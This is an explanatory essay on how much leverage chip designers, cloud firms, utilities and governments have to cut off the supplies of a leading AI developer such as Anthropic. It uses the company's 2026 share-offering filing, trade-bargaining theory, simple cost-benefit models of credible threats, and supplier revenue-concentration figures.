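# How the value of a leading AI project makes cutting off its supplies costly

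## Who supplies a leading AI project and what they could withhold

An AI project is a developer of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), together with its models, staff and computing capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs one, as do OpenAI and Google. Every such project needs very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them, and other firms supply much of this.

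People who think about what would happen if one AI project pulled far ahead of the others often cite its need for outside supplies as a check on it, because suppliers could cut it off if it became dangerous or too powerful. This check works only if someone is willing to use it. Suppliers earn revenue from a leading project, governments gain military capability and economic growth from it, and customers build their work on it, so whoever cuts it off loses something too. How effective the check is depends on how large those losses are and who bears them.

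*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought that its author calls speculative, works through one version of the scenario. Once AI can do most labour, output pays for more AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. An early lead then widens until the leader makes nearly everything. The essay is mainly about countries; an appendix describes a single company doing this as less likely, though "strikingly plausible". One objection is that no country can make advanced chips alone. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that if the leader already produced more than half of world output, it would still be ahead after a sudden end to trade that cut everyone's output to a third of its former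 level. Because it could fall back on its own production, it could bargain for trade on its own terms.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, went further, claiming that even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The claim depends heavily on that condition, which assumes that others would not take actions that would also do them some harm.

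An input cutoff means withholding chips, cloud capacity or electricity from a project. Sanctions researchers call the party that threatens or imposes a cutoff the sender. The cost to the sender is whatever it loses by doing so. A sender has leverage if it can change the project's conduct by threatening a cutoff that would hurt the project and that the project believes the sender would impose. That belief is reasonable only if the sender would still choose to impose the cutoff after the project had defied the threat.

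### From chip design to electricity

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the usual reasons for treating chips as a point of control. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of power, so outsiders may notice it. Officials can measure computing power. A seller can physically withhold chips, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. Several key steps in the supply chain each depend on very few firms. The last two reasons matter most for a cutoff, because refusing to supply something achieves little if the buyer can copy it or buy it elsewhere.

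Much of what outsiders know about the supply contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before offering shares to the public. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so the supply chain described below is mostly Anthropic's. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so a warning in the filing is weak evidence that the event is likely, and the contract terms are better evidence.

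**Chip designers.** Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), the most widely sold kind of AI chip. Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs Trainium. Anthropic uses all of these. A designer could refuse new orders or move a customer to the back of the queue, but if it had a contract covering those chips, it would have to find an exit in the terms or break them. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the Broadcom leases and the AMD supply agreement bind Anthropic almost completely. The article gives much less detail about when the sellers may leave.

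Observer noted that Nvidia has no direct supply contract of the same kind with Anthropic. Anthropic rents Nvidia's chips from firms that buy them, including Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, so Nvidia could hardly cut off Anthropic alone without those customers' help.

Governments can also order a chip designer to stop supplying a project. The United States has used export controls on AI chips against foreign rivals. Those controls govern sales abroad, so the host government (the one with legal authority over the project and most of its data centres) would need some other legal power to cut off a project at home.

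Refusing new orders also takes effect slowly, because installed chips keep running and Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available.

**The chip factory.** Most of these firms design chips and have others manufacture them, above all Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to the filing quoted in the Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*, most of the world's most advanced capacity is in Taiwan, factories elsewhere "remain in early stages", and TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. Anthropic lists dangers including war, blockade, trade restrictions, economic coercion and earthquakes. These would hit every buyer of advanced chips at once.

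TSMC would find it hard to target a single AI developer, because it takes orders from chip designers, and a finished GPU can go to any of the designer's customers. It could restrict supplies to a designer, or to a whole country if a government told it to, but the designer would then decide which customers go short. It is uncertain how long chip production will stay this concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats access to chips as a key means of controlling AI development, warns that countries could eventually escape that control by building their own chip production. Anthropic forecasts that new factories may not relieve the concentration "within the foreseeable future".

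**Cloud and data-centre owners** come closest to being able to switch a project off, because they can quickly stop serving a named customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres and chips on which Anthropic's models run (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues 2024) proposed that governments require cloud firms to act as "enforcers" of AI rules, much as airlines must refuse to board certain passengers. The firms could restrict a developer's access or disable a system that breaks the law. A cloud firm acting on its own initiative is bound by its contracts.

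The terms of those contracts are only partly public. SpaceXAI's are the clearest. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Either side can end most of the deal with Lambda, a smaller computing firm, if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building in time. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Tom's Hardware describes only Anthropic's rights to exit, which are narrow.

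A cloud owner can also limit a project's capacity without cancelling its contract. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, suppliers, sales channels and competitors. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the filing warns such suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs". According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic was already struggling to get enough capacity from all three companies as they came to see it as a rival. That report rests on accounts of a leaked draft, and chips and power are scarce everywhere, so it is hard to tell whether rivalry or general scarcity caused the shortfall.

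Anthropic has been trying to reduce this dependence. It wrote software that moves work between different chips and clouds, which makes it easier to replace one supplier with another. It has also begun Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other firms operate for it. The first such site opened in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). This arrangement divides the power to withhold supplies among landlords, chip lessors and operators, and leaves direct competitors with less of it. The company still depends on outside suppliers, however, and its IPO filing admits that if a major facility failed, the others might not easily take over its load, according to *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

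If the leading project belonged to Google, it would depend less on outside suppliers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* distinguishes young companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which must rely on others for computing power, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which have the money and credit to buy chips and build for themselves. Google also designs its own AI chips and owns its own cloud, so no outside cloud firm could cut off its computing power. Anyone trying to do so would have to act through Broadcom, the chip factory or the power supply.

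**Electricity** for a leading AI project comes from utilities, grid operators and, increasingly, the owners of private power plants. They could refuse or delay a new connection, or disconnect a site. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, about as much power as all the homes in Chicago use. Anthropic aims to double that capacity in 2027.

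A regulated American utility generally must serve customers in its territory who pay the approved rate, so cutting one off because of its conduct would normally require action by a regulator or a court. New sites are more exposed because local officials can withhold a permit. Anthropic says opposition to large data centres has become more organised, and NDTV Profit lists access to electricity and water among the filing's risks. Veni Dhir, head of corporate venture capital at ADP Ventures, told Observer that "electricity and permitted capacity" now limit AI growth more than models do.

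Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's planned sites will burn natural gas on the premises, and that some of its power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years. These arrangements include take-or-pay terms, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. A private plant on such terms lets the project avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the project then depends on a single owner, who has built the plant for a single tenant.

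### Training and inference

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of data through thousands of chips, often for months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to respond to users' requests is called inference. Training and inference use the same sort of hardware, but a project depends on its suppliers differently for each.

If a project loses computing power for training, its next model will be late or weaker, and outsiders may not notice for months. Customers notice a loss of computing power for inference within the hour, and revenue falls as the service degrades. A sender worried about what a project might build next would therefore want to cut its computing power for training. One who wanted a quick and visible effect would cut computing power for inference, which would also hurt many bystanders.

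Training and research take the larger share of spending on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This internal use is hard to classify, because running Claude to help write the next Claude is technically inference, but its purpose is to build a model.

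Anthropic treats its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a supplier withdrew a quarter of the chips, the project would therefore choose which work to cut. It could keep training at full speed while customers waited, or slow training to keep serving customers and protect its income. Heim and colleagues say that a cloud firm can probably tell a big training run from inference using billing records and basic data on hardware use, without reading the customer's code, and so could restrict one and spare the other. They also say that nobody has yet made such methods robust against a customer who tries to disguise the work.

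### Cutting off inputs, banning a product and ceasing to buy

People use "cut off" to describe three different things a government or company can do to an AI developer. In an input cutoff, a supplier stops delivering, and the project loses the means to train and run models. In a product ban, a government forbids the project to offer a model to some or all users. The project keeps its chips and could use the idle ones for training as long as it can pay for them. When a customer stops buying, the project loses only income, at least at first.

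Most of the real cases of 2026 are product bans and lost purchases. In June the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, citing security. According to Jan Karstens, a software executive interviewed for ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, the order was to keep foreign nationals out, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Three months earlier, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. That fight was over whether the military would buy Anthropic's products. Other cases are purely commercial. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, both very large Anthropic customers, have been pushing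 staff towards tools built in-house.

The closest case to an input cutoff in this record is the shortage of cloud capacity that RTTNews describes, and its report mentions no demand that Anthropic could have met to end the shortage. The events of 2026 therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about what buyers and users lose when a model becomes unavailable, but almost none about what a chip or cloud supplier would do in a confrontation.

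Losing customers can also cause a project to lose supplies. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers much of the money. If enough customers left, the company could default, which would give even a supplier that had never wanted a confrontation grounds to take back its equipment. This process is slow, and no single party applying pressure controls it.

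Four groups stand to lose when a leading AI project's supplies are cut off. Suppliers lose revenue from a customer that has promised them years of payments, and several also own part of the project. The host government's military loses tools its staff have built into their work. The treasury loses tax revenue, and the wider economy loses investment and any growth the project was bringing. Customers lose models that run inside their products and routines, and must quickly find a substitute.

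## When a threat to cut off supply is believable

Much of the theory about such threats comes from the study of trade between countries. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which argued that a government that can interrupt trade has power over any country the interruption would hurt. That power is greater when the other country gains more from the trade, and when finding other partners would be slower and more painful. Germany in the 1930s took a large share of the exports of its small neighbours to the south-east, while each of them accounted for little of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt them far more than Germany. Analysts went back to the book in 2025 to make sense of President Trump's tariffs, as the Lowy Institute's *Hirschman's warning* (2025) noted.

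### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, extended the idea to any two parties, from children at play to nations. Emerson was a sociologist, and he objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. In his account, B depends on A more strongly the more B wants something A can provide, and less strongly the more easily B can get it elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He set the two equal:

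Pab = Dba and Pba = Dab

Here Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. If the two parties are equally dependent, neither has an advantage, but Emerson held that their power does not cancel out, because each can still strongly influence what the other does. A cloud firm and an AI project that would both suffer badly if they stopped doing business therefore have a good deal of power over each other.

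In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling makes a similar point about war. Opposing armies can cancel each other's strength, but one side's ability to cause pain is typically no smaller because the other side can cause pain too. The other side's ability to hurt back does affect how willing the first side is to cause pain and how credible its threats are. So if a cloud firm earns a lot of money from a project, a cutoff would do the project just as much damage as it would otherwise, but the project's leaders have more reason to doubt that it will happen.

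Emerson thought unequal relations tend to shift because the stronger party uses its advantage and the weaker one reacts. The weaker party can learn to want less, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or combine with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. Anthropic's software for moving work between different chips is an example of finding other sources. Amazon's and Google's shareholdings in Anthropic give those suppliers more reason to value the relationship, whatever their motive for buying the shares.

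How much a party depends on a supply also changes with time. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) note that a country that imports all its oil is likely to depend much more on uninterrupted deliveries than one that imports furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value. They distinguish sensitivity, the harm a break in supply does before anyone has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after people have changed their policies and suppliers. A company whose product runs on Claude would be very sensitive to losing it overnight, but not very vulnerable if a rival model could do the work after a few weeks of engineering.

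Keohane and Nye thought uneven dependence was the most likely source of influence between countries that trade. But they distinguished having the resources for power from getting the outcome one wants, and they claimed only that less dependent parties can "often" make use of their position. Later summaries of their work sometimes understate this caution.

Hirschman, Emerson and the early work on interdependence mostly considered parties in pairs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at whole networks, such as the one banks use to send each other payment instructions. Large networks tend to develop hubs through which most of the traffic passes. A government with authority over a hub can, in their terms, watch what others are doing (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*,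 defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which may have had no presence in the United States.

This was partly a reply to Nye, who had argued that countries with entangled economies and information systems are less likely to attack each other, because they would also damage themselves. Farrell and Newman answered that networks can leave one side much more exposed than the other, and for a long time. But in their own cases, the United States could not always use this exposure to cut others off. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and domestic institutions to make the hub firms hand over information and exclude other countries. In internet communications, the United States could get information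 from the hub firms but lacked the institutions to make them exclude another state. A government that hopes to use a cloud firm as a chokepoint faces the same difficulty if it has no legal power to order the firm to cut off service.

A cloud firm that relies on a few very large AI developers also differs from the hubs in that research because it cannot cut one off cheaply, whereas a hub serving thousands of users usually can.

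### Wagner's objection

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner used bargaining theory to show that uneven dependence does not imply influence. Suppose that a supplier needs an AI project less than the project needs the supplier. A party that can more easily walk away normally gets better terms, so the supplier will already have used its advantage when the two agreed on a price. If it now threatens to walk away unless the project also changes its conduct, it is trying to use an advantage that the price already reflects.

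The supplier can still get what it wants, but only by accepting less money. The two sides will make that exchange only if both prefer it to bargaining over money alone. According to Wagner, which side is more dependent, and by how much, does not affect whether they prefer it.

Suppose a supplier and an AI project together gain $10 billion a year from doing business, with $7 billion going to the supplier and $3 billion to the project. The supplier would like the project to abandon a line of research worth $2 billion a year to the project. If abandoning it is worth only $1 billion a year to the supplier, the two cannot make a deal, because the project would want a discount of at least $2 billion and the supplier would offer at most $1 billion. If it is worth $5 billion to the supplier, any discount between $2 billion and $5 billion leaves both better off. The way they split the $10 billion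 does not affect either result.

The supplier could not replace the discount with a believable threat to leave, even though the project would rather lose $2 billion by changing its conduct than $3 billion by losing the supplier. Leaving would cost the supplier $7 billion, and the project knows this. For the same reason, the supplier could not use the threat to get another $2 billion in cash when they first set the price, and asking for a change of conduct instead of cash doesn't make the threat more believable.

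Wagner says his main conclusion requires only that bargainers reach an agreement both prefer to having none, and that no other agreement would have been better for one without being worse for the other. One consequence is that a large country that sets its tariffs to gain as much as possible from trade gives up any chance of using that trade for political influence. He also thought uneven dependence would matter even less with more than two parties, though he called the theory of such bargaining difficult and controversial.

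Some readers had defended Hirschman by pointing out that Germany paid more than world prices for eastern European exports. On that reading, Germany was buying influence with a subsidy, which is the kind of exchange Wagner allows. Wagner replied that Hirschman had explicitly denied that subsidies were necessary. Hirschman believed that even "harmless" trade between big and small countries, or rich and poor ones, contained the elements of power.

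I think that Wagner is right about a supplier and a project that have just agreed terms with full knowledge of each other's position.

 Real supply contracts depart from that case in several ways, and the simpler view recovers some of its force in each.

A project that buys capacity more than a year ahead, as Anthropic does, can come to need its supplier much more than it did at signing, while the price stays the same. This gives the supplier leverage, but it can use that leverage only by breaking the contract or waiting until the terms let it leave.

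Wagner conceded that when buyers face an interruption, a supplier's bargaining power may exceed its market power, especially if something other than price decides who gets the scarce goods. The market for advanced chips is close to this case, because a designer that cannot fill every order has to choose which customers get less than they ordered.

The host government does not negotiate the price of chips, so that price does not reflect its power to stop a delivery. It may already have used some of that power in bargaining over military contracts or permits. But officials generally cannot sell a company a promise to leave it alone, so the government probably still has much of that power.

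How much a project depends on a supply also limits what a threat to cut it off can achieve, because the project will not give up more to avoid a cutoff than it would lose from one.

### A model of the decision

Suppose that a project has defied a threat and the sender must now decide whether to go ahead. Let B be the harm that a cutoff would avert, in money, as the sender values it. Let q be the chance that the cutoff averts that harm, and C the cost to the sender. The sender goes ahead if

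qB > C

The cost depends on what the sender normally gets from the project and how much of it the sender can replace:

C = v(1 − s)T

Here v is the value the sender receives in a year, s is the share of that value that substitutes replace, and T is the length of the cutoff in years. For a supplier, v is closer to profit than to revenue, and a substitute is another buyer for the same chips. For a government, v includes military usefulness and tax revenue.

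As a hypothetical example, let v be $100 billion, s be 0.6 and T be half a year. Then C is 100 × 0.4 × 0.5, or $20 billion. If the cutoff has an even chance of working (q = 0.5), the threat is credible only if the harm averted exceeds $40 billion. If substitutes replaced only a fifth of the value (s = 0.2), C would be $40 billion and the harm averted would have to exceed $80 billion. Halving q to 0.25 while keeping s at 0.6 would also raise the threshold to $80 billion.

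The value of s here is an average over the whole cutoff, so it doesn't distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. An s of 0.6 could mean that the sender replaces nothing for two months and 90 per cent for the next four. The first two months would then cost about $16.7 billion, the next four about $3.3 billion, and another six months $5 billion more. Such a cutoff would be hard to start but fairly cheap to continue, so a project that expected to outlast the sender could be making a bad mistake.

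The model leaves out some costs and benefits of carrying out a threat. Damages for breaking a contract, retaliation by the project, and the loss of other customers who worry they might be next would all add to C. But a sender that expects to make more threats in future gains something by carrying out this one.

A credible threat can still fail, because the project has its own sum to do. Let L be what a cutoff would cost the project, K the cost of complying, and p the chance, in the project's estimation, that the sender will go through with it. The project yields only if

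pL > K

If a cutoff would cost the project $30 billion and compliance would cost $10 billion, the project will yield once it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above one in three. If compliance would cost $35 billion, it will not yield even if it is certain the cutoff will happen. A demand to delay one model by a month is therefore much more likely to succeed than a demand to stop developing models, even when the same supplier makes both demands and would carry out either threat.

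When both conditions clearly hold and both sides know it, the project gives way and no cutoff happens. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, found evidence of this kind among countries, which engaged and negotiated with each other more when threats to disrupt trade between them became more credible. That so few AI input cutoffs are on record could therefore mean either that suppliers' threats are not believable or that projects avoid provoking a cutoff.

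### Why a supplier may refuse where a government would act

The harm that a cutoff would avert and the cost of the cutoff often fall on different people. A supplier compares its own share of each, and these shares can be very unequal.

Suppose that C is still $20 billion and q is still 0.5, but that B, counted over everyone affected, is $100 billion. The expected benefit of a cutoff is then $50 billion, well above its cost to the world as a whole. If the supplier would bear $15 billion of that cost and 2 per cent of the harm would have fallen on it, its own expected benefit is only $1 billion, so it keeps delivering. The total harm would have to exceed $1.5 trillion for refusing to be worthwhile. If 80 per cent of the harm would have fallen on one country, its government would expect a benefit of $40 billion at a cost of at most $20 billion, and would order the cutoff. These figures too are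 only illustrative, but the gap between the supplier's incentives and the world's would remain large under many others.

A supplier acting alone also faces a lower q. If the project can get the same chips elsewhere, refusing to sell prevents little harm, and a competitor gets the revenue.

Suppliers can also have private incentives to cut off a project. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic but also compete with it. A supplier that competes with a project could gain customers if the project failed, which would offset some of the supplier's losses. It might then cut off a project that posed little danger, and it would have a strong incentive to give safety as its motive.

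Governments also weigh harms and benefits to the public imperfectly. A national government may give little weight to harm abroad. Wagner noted that governments can value trade differently from the market, partly because producers have political influence. A large supplier with many employees and shareholders can lobby against a cutoff order that would benefit the country overall. Still, a government is accountable for far more of the harm than any supplier is. When governments compel hub firms to exclude someone, as Farrell and Newman describe, the decision no longer rests with the firm that would lose the revenue.

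### Waiting for evidence, and binding oneself in advance

The analysis so far assumes that the sender knows B. In practice, B is an estimate of harm that has not happened yet, and people who study AI disagree enormously about it.

Suppose a sender thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is $120 billion and a 70 per cent chance that it is $10 billion, for an average of $43 billion. With q at 0.5 and C at $20 billion, acting now yields an expected net gain of $1.5 billion, so under the simple rule the sender should cut off supply. But suppose tests due in three months will show which figure is right. If the sender waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will learn the danger is real and act, for a net gain of $40 billion. Otherwise it will do nothing, at no loss. Waiting is therefore worth $12 billion on average, eight times as much as acting now. The sender should act now only if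 it thinks there is more than about a seven in eight chance that the delay would make a cutoff useless.

Economists use the same reasoning for any costly step that nobody can fully undo. It is sound when good evidence is coming and the danger won't grow in the meantime, but it works badly when the danger grows quickly or when only the harm itself would be conclusive evidence. A project usually knows more about its own models than outsiders do, and one that feared a cutoff would have a motive to withhold worrying test results, because suppliers would wait longer if they were unsure of the danger.

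The project is also uncertain, because it doesn't know how much harm the sender believes a cutoff would prevent. It may defy a threat because it wrongly believes the sender is bluffing. Wagner's model assumes that the parties have complete information, and he observed that bargaining theory attributes most open haggling to incomplete information.

A sender whose threat is not credible can sometimes make it credible by giving up its freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quotes the central claim of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a general who burns the bridges behind his army cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows this has to expect the army to fight.

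If the expected benefit of acting in the model, qB, is $15 billion and the cost, C, is $20 billion, the project can see that the sender would lose $5 billion by carrying out its threat, so it ignores the threat. But if the sender has arranged to face a penalty of more than $5 billion for failing to act, carrying out the threat becomes cheaper than backing down, and the project has reason to believe the threat. A law could create such a penalty by requiring cloud firms to suspend a developer once an inspector finds a specified breach, and by heavily fining firms that keep serving it.

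This kind of commitment works only if the project knows about it before deciding whether to defy the sender and believes that nobody can quietly undo it. Even then, the project might defy the sender, who would have to go through with a cutoff that costs more than it is worth. A badly written trigger could also shut down a project that had done nothing wrong.

Preparing substitutes is safer because it lowers the cost of acting without forcing anyone to act. If the sender in this example could raise s from 0.6 to 0.75, C would fall to $12.5 billion and the threat would be credible with no penalty. Liu and Yang found that countries do something comparable. When relations worsen and they expect disputes, they adjust their trade to build up power over each other.

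A long supply contract can also protect a project, because the supplier would owe damages for breaking it, which makes a cutoff more expensive. But SpaceXAI could carry out a threat to stop supplying Anthropic without breaching its contract once its right to cancel begins in early 2027.

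## How much chip and cloud revenue comes from a few AI developers

The best outside evidence on what suppliers would lose from a cutoff is their published accounts, but these mostly give revenue from customers, not profit. Many also leave out how much of that revenue comes from any particular AI developer.

### How to read a supplier's accounts

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10 per cent or more of its revenue, and the amount. The company need not name the customer. A developer can therefore go unmentioned if it provides 9 per cent of a supplier's revenue, or if it provides far more through several intermediaries that each account for less than 10 per cent.

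A supplier records revenue only as it delivers. Contracts signed but not yet fulfilled make up its backlog, which it reports in its accounts as remaining performance obligations. That figure generally leaves out sums the customer could avoid by cancelling without a real penalty.

Backlog can show a cloud firm's future dependence on a customer before it appears in revenue, but it can also exaggerate that dependence. Suppose a firm has a backlog of $400 billion, half of it from one AI developer over ten years and half from all other customers over two. The developer accounts for 50 per cent of the backlog, but if deliveries are spread evenly, it will provide only $20 billion of the next year's $120 billion, or 17 per cent.

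The figures below cover different dates and measure different things, so they do not give a ranking of suppliers.

| Supplier | Measure | Figure | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Three largest direct customers' shares of revenue | 14%, 11% and 11% | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's share of revenue | Almost 11% | Quarter to 30 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's share of commercial backlog | About 45% | 31 December 2025 |
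| Microsoft | Anthropic's minimum commitment | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Oracle | OpenAI's 2025 agreement, against total backlog | Over $300 billion, against $638 billion | Backlog at 31 May 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic's minimum commitment | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's minimum commitment | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Broadcom | Rent on Anthropic's equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages from 2026 |
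| CoreWeave | Largest customer's share of revenue | 30% | September 2026 quarter |
| Nebius | Largest customer's share of revenue | 33% | September 2026 quarter |

### Nvidia's customers are often not the users of its chips

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Three direct customers together provided about 36 per cent of total revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). The accounts don't show that these customers are big AI companies.

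In its report for the previous quarter, Nvidia (2026) defined direct customers as those who buy from it and indirect customers as those who buy its products through direct customers. Direct customers include distributors and firms that assemble servers, as well as some cloud companies and AI developers. If an assembler builds servers for Microsoft, and Microsoft rents them to OpenAI, the assembler is the direct customer and Microsoft is an indirect customer. OpenAI's part in the demand may not show up.

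Buyers' locations give some idea of how common this is. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, provided 28 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Direct customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue also change abruptly. Three customers provided 16, 15 and 13 per cent of revenue over the half-year to 26 July, but only one reached 10 per cent in the second quarter of that period. At least one of the two largest must therefore have dropped from about a fifth of revenue or more to less than a tenth from one quarter to the next. The final users' needs are unlikely to have changed that fast. More likely, orders moved from one assembler to another or deliveries were uneven.

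TechSpot's *Nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue tied to two mystery customers, filing shows* reported that two indirect customers each accounted for more than a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter of 2025, buying mostly through its two largest direct customers. Nvidia also disclosed that an unnamed "AI research and development company" had provided a "meaningful" amount of revenue, both directly and through others. Nvidia gave no percentage, but this is good evidence that at least one AI developer was an important source of its revenue.

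Nvidia now divides its data-centre sales into two groups. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, bought $60.1 billion of equipment in the October quarter, and a group combining AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Anthropic rents from companies in both groups, so neither figure shows how much demand comes from AI developers.

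Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI goes beyond sales. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's payments on 20-year leases at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, up to $105 billion. The guarantees take effect as the buildings enter service, which Nvidia expects to begin in its fiscal year 2029, and the amount it could owe shrinks as OpenAI pays. If OpenAI stopped paying once they are in effect, Nvidia could lose a buyer and owe the landlord money.

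Nvidia has also committed to buying from its own suppliers. These commitments reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion in July, and about 70 per cent of the total falls due by January 2028. If a large source of demand disappeared, Nvidia would still have to take the components or negotiate a release from the commitments. It could probably sell many of the chips to other customers while chips remain scarce, but that would be harder if several AI developers cut back at once.

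### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares. For a supplier whose customers have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, written as fractions, it is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if a single customer buys everything and 0.1 if ten customers buy equal amounts. Squaring the shares gives large customers extra weight, so a customer with 30 per cent adds nine times as much to the index as one with 10 per cent.

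Nvidia's three largest direct customers in the October quarter contribute

0.14² + 0.11² + 0.11² = 0.0196 + 0.0121 + 0.0121 = 0.0438

The other 64 per cent of revenue came from customers below the 10 per cent threshold. If they were all tiny, they would add almost nothing to Nvidia's index. They would add at most about 0.062, if six had just under 10 per cent each and one had 4 per cent. The index was therefore between about 0.044 and 0.105, equivalent to between 9 and 23 customers of equal size.

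Nebius, a cloud firm that specialises in AI computing, has more concentrated revenue than Nvidia. Its largest customer alone adds 0.33², or 0.109, to its index, which is about the highest Nvidia's whole index could be. The largest customer of CoreWeave, another specialist cloud firm, adds 0.09 to CoreWeave's index.

But an index of direct customers can be a poor measure of how much revenue comes from each company that ultimately pays for the chips, which is what matters for a threat against an AI developer. If Nvidia's three largest direct customers were all assembling servers for the same company, that company would account for 36 per cent of revenue and add 0.13 to the index, instead of the 0.044 that the three add when counted separately. If each assembler served dozens of companies, Nvidia's revenue would be less concentrated than its direct sales indicate.

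Adding up one developer's shares of different suppliers' revenue can also mislead, because the same dollar may appear in more than one supplier's revenue. For example, when OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing, Microsoft can spend some of the money on Nvidia's chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay and promise the clouds

Microsoft provides the clearest figures on a supplier's revenue from one developer. It received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11 per cent of its $92.3 billion revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In the previous fiscal year it received $24.1 billion from OpenAI, or about $6 billion a quarter.

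The $10 billion includes both payments for computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Press reports put that share at 20 per cent, though neither company has publicly confirmed the figure. Microsoft has not said how much of the $10 billion comes from each source. The split matters because the revenue share costs Microsoft very little to earn, while it must build and power data centres to sell computing.

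OpenAI makes up a much larger part of Microsoft's future business. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the company's $625 billion commercial backlog. Much of OpenAI's share came from its promise in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. The backlog was $677 billion on 30 September 2026, slightly less than in June, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). OpenAI's share has probably changed since January, because Microsoft has delivered some of what OpenAI ordered and signed contracts with others.

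Oracle's backlog reached $638 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, more than four times its level a year earlier. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. If all of that was still in the backlog, OpenAI accounted for nearly half. This is a rough estimate, because Oracle may already have delivered some of the capacity and the terms may have changed.

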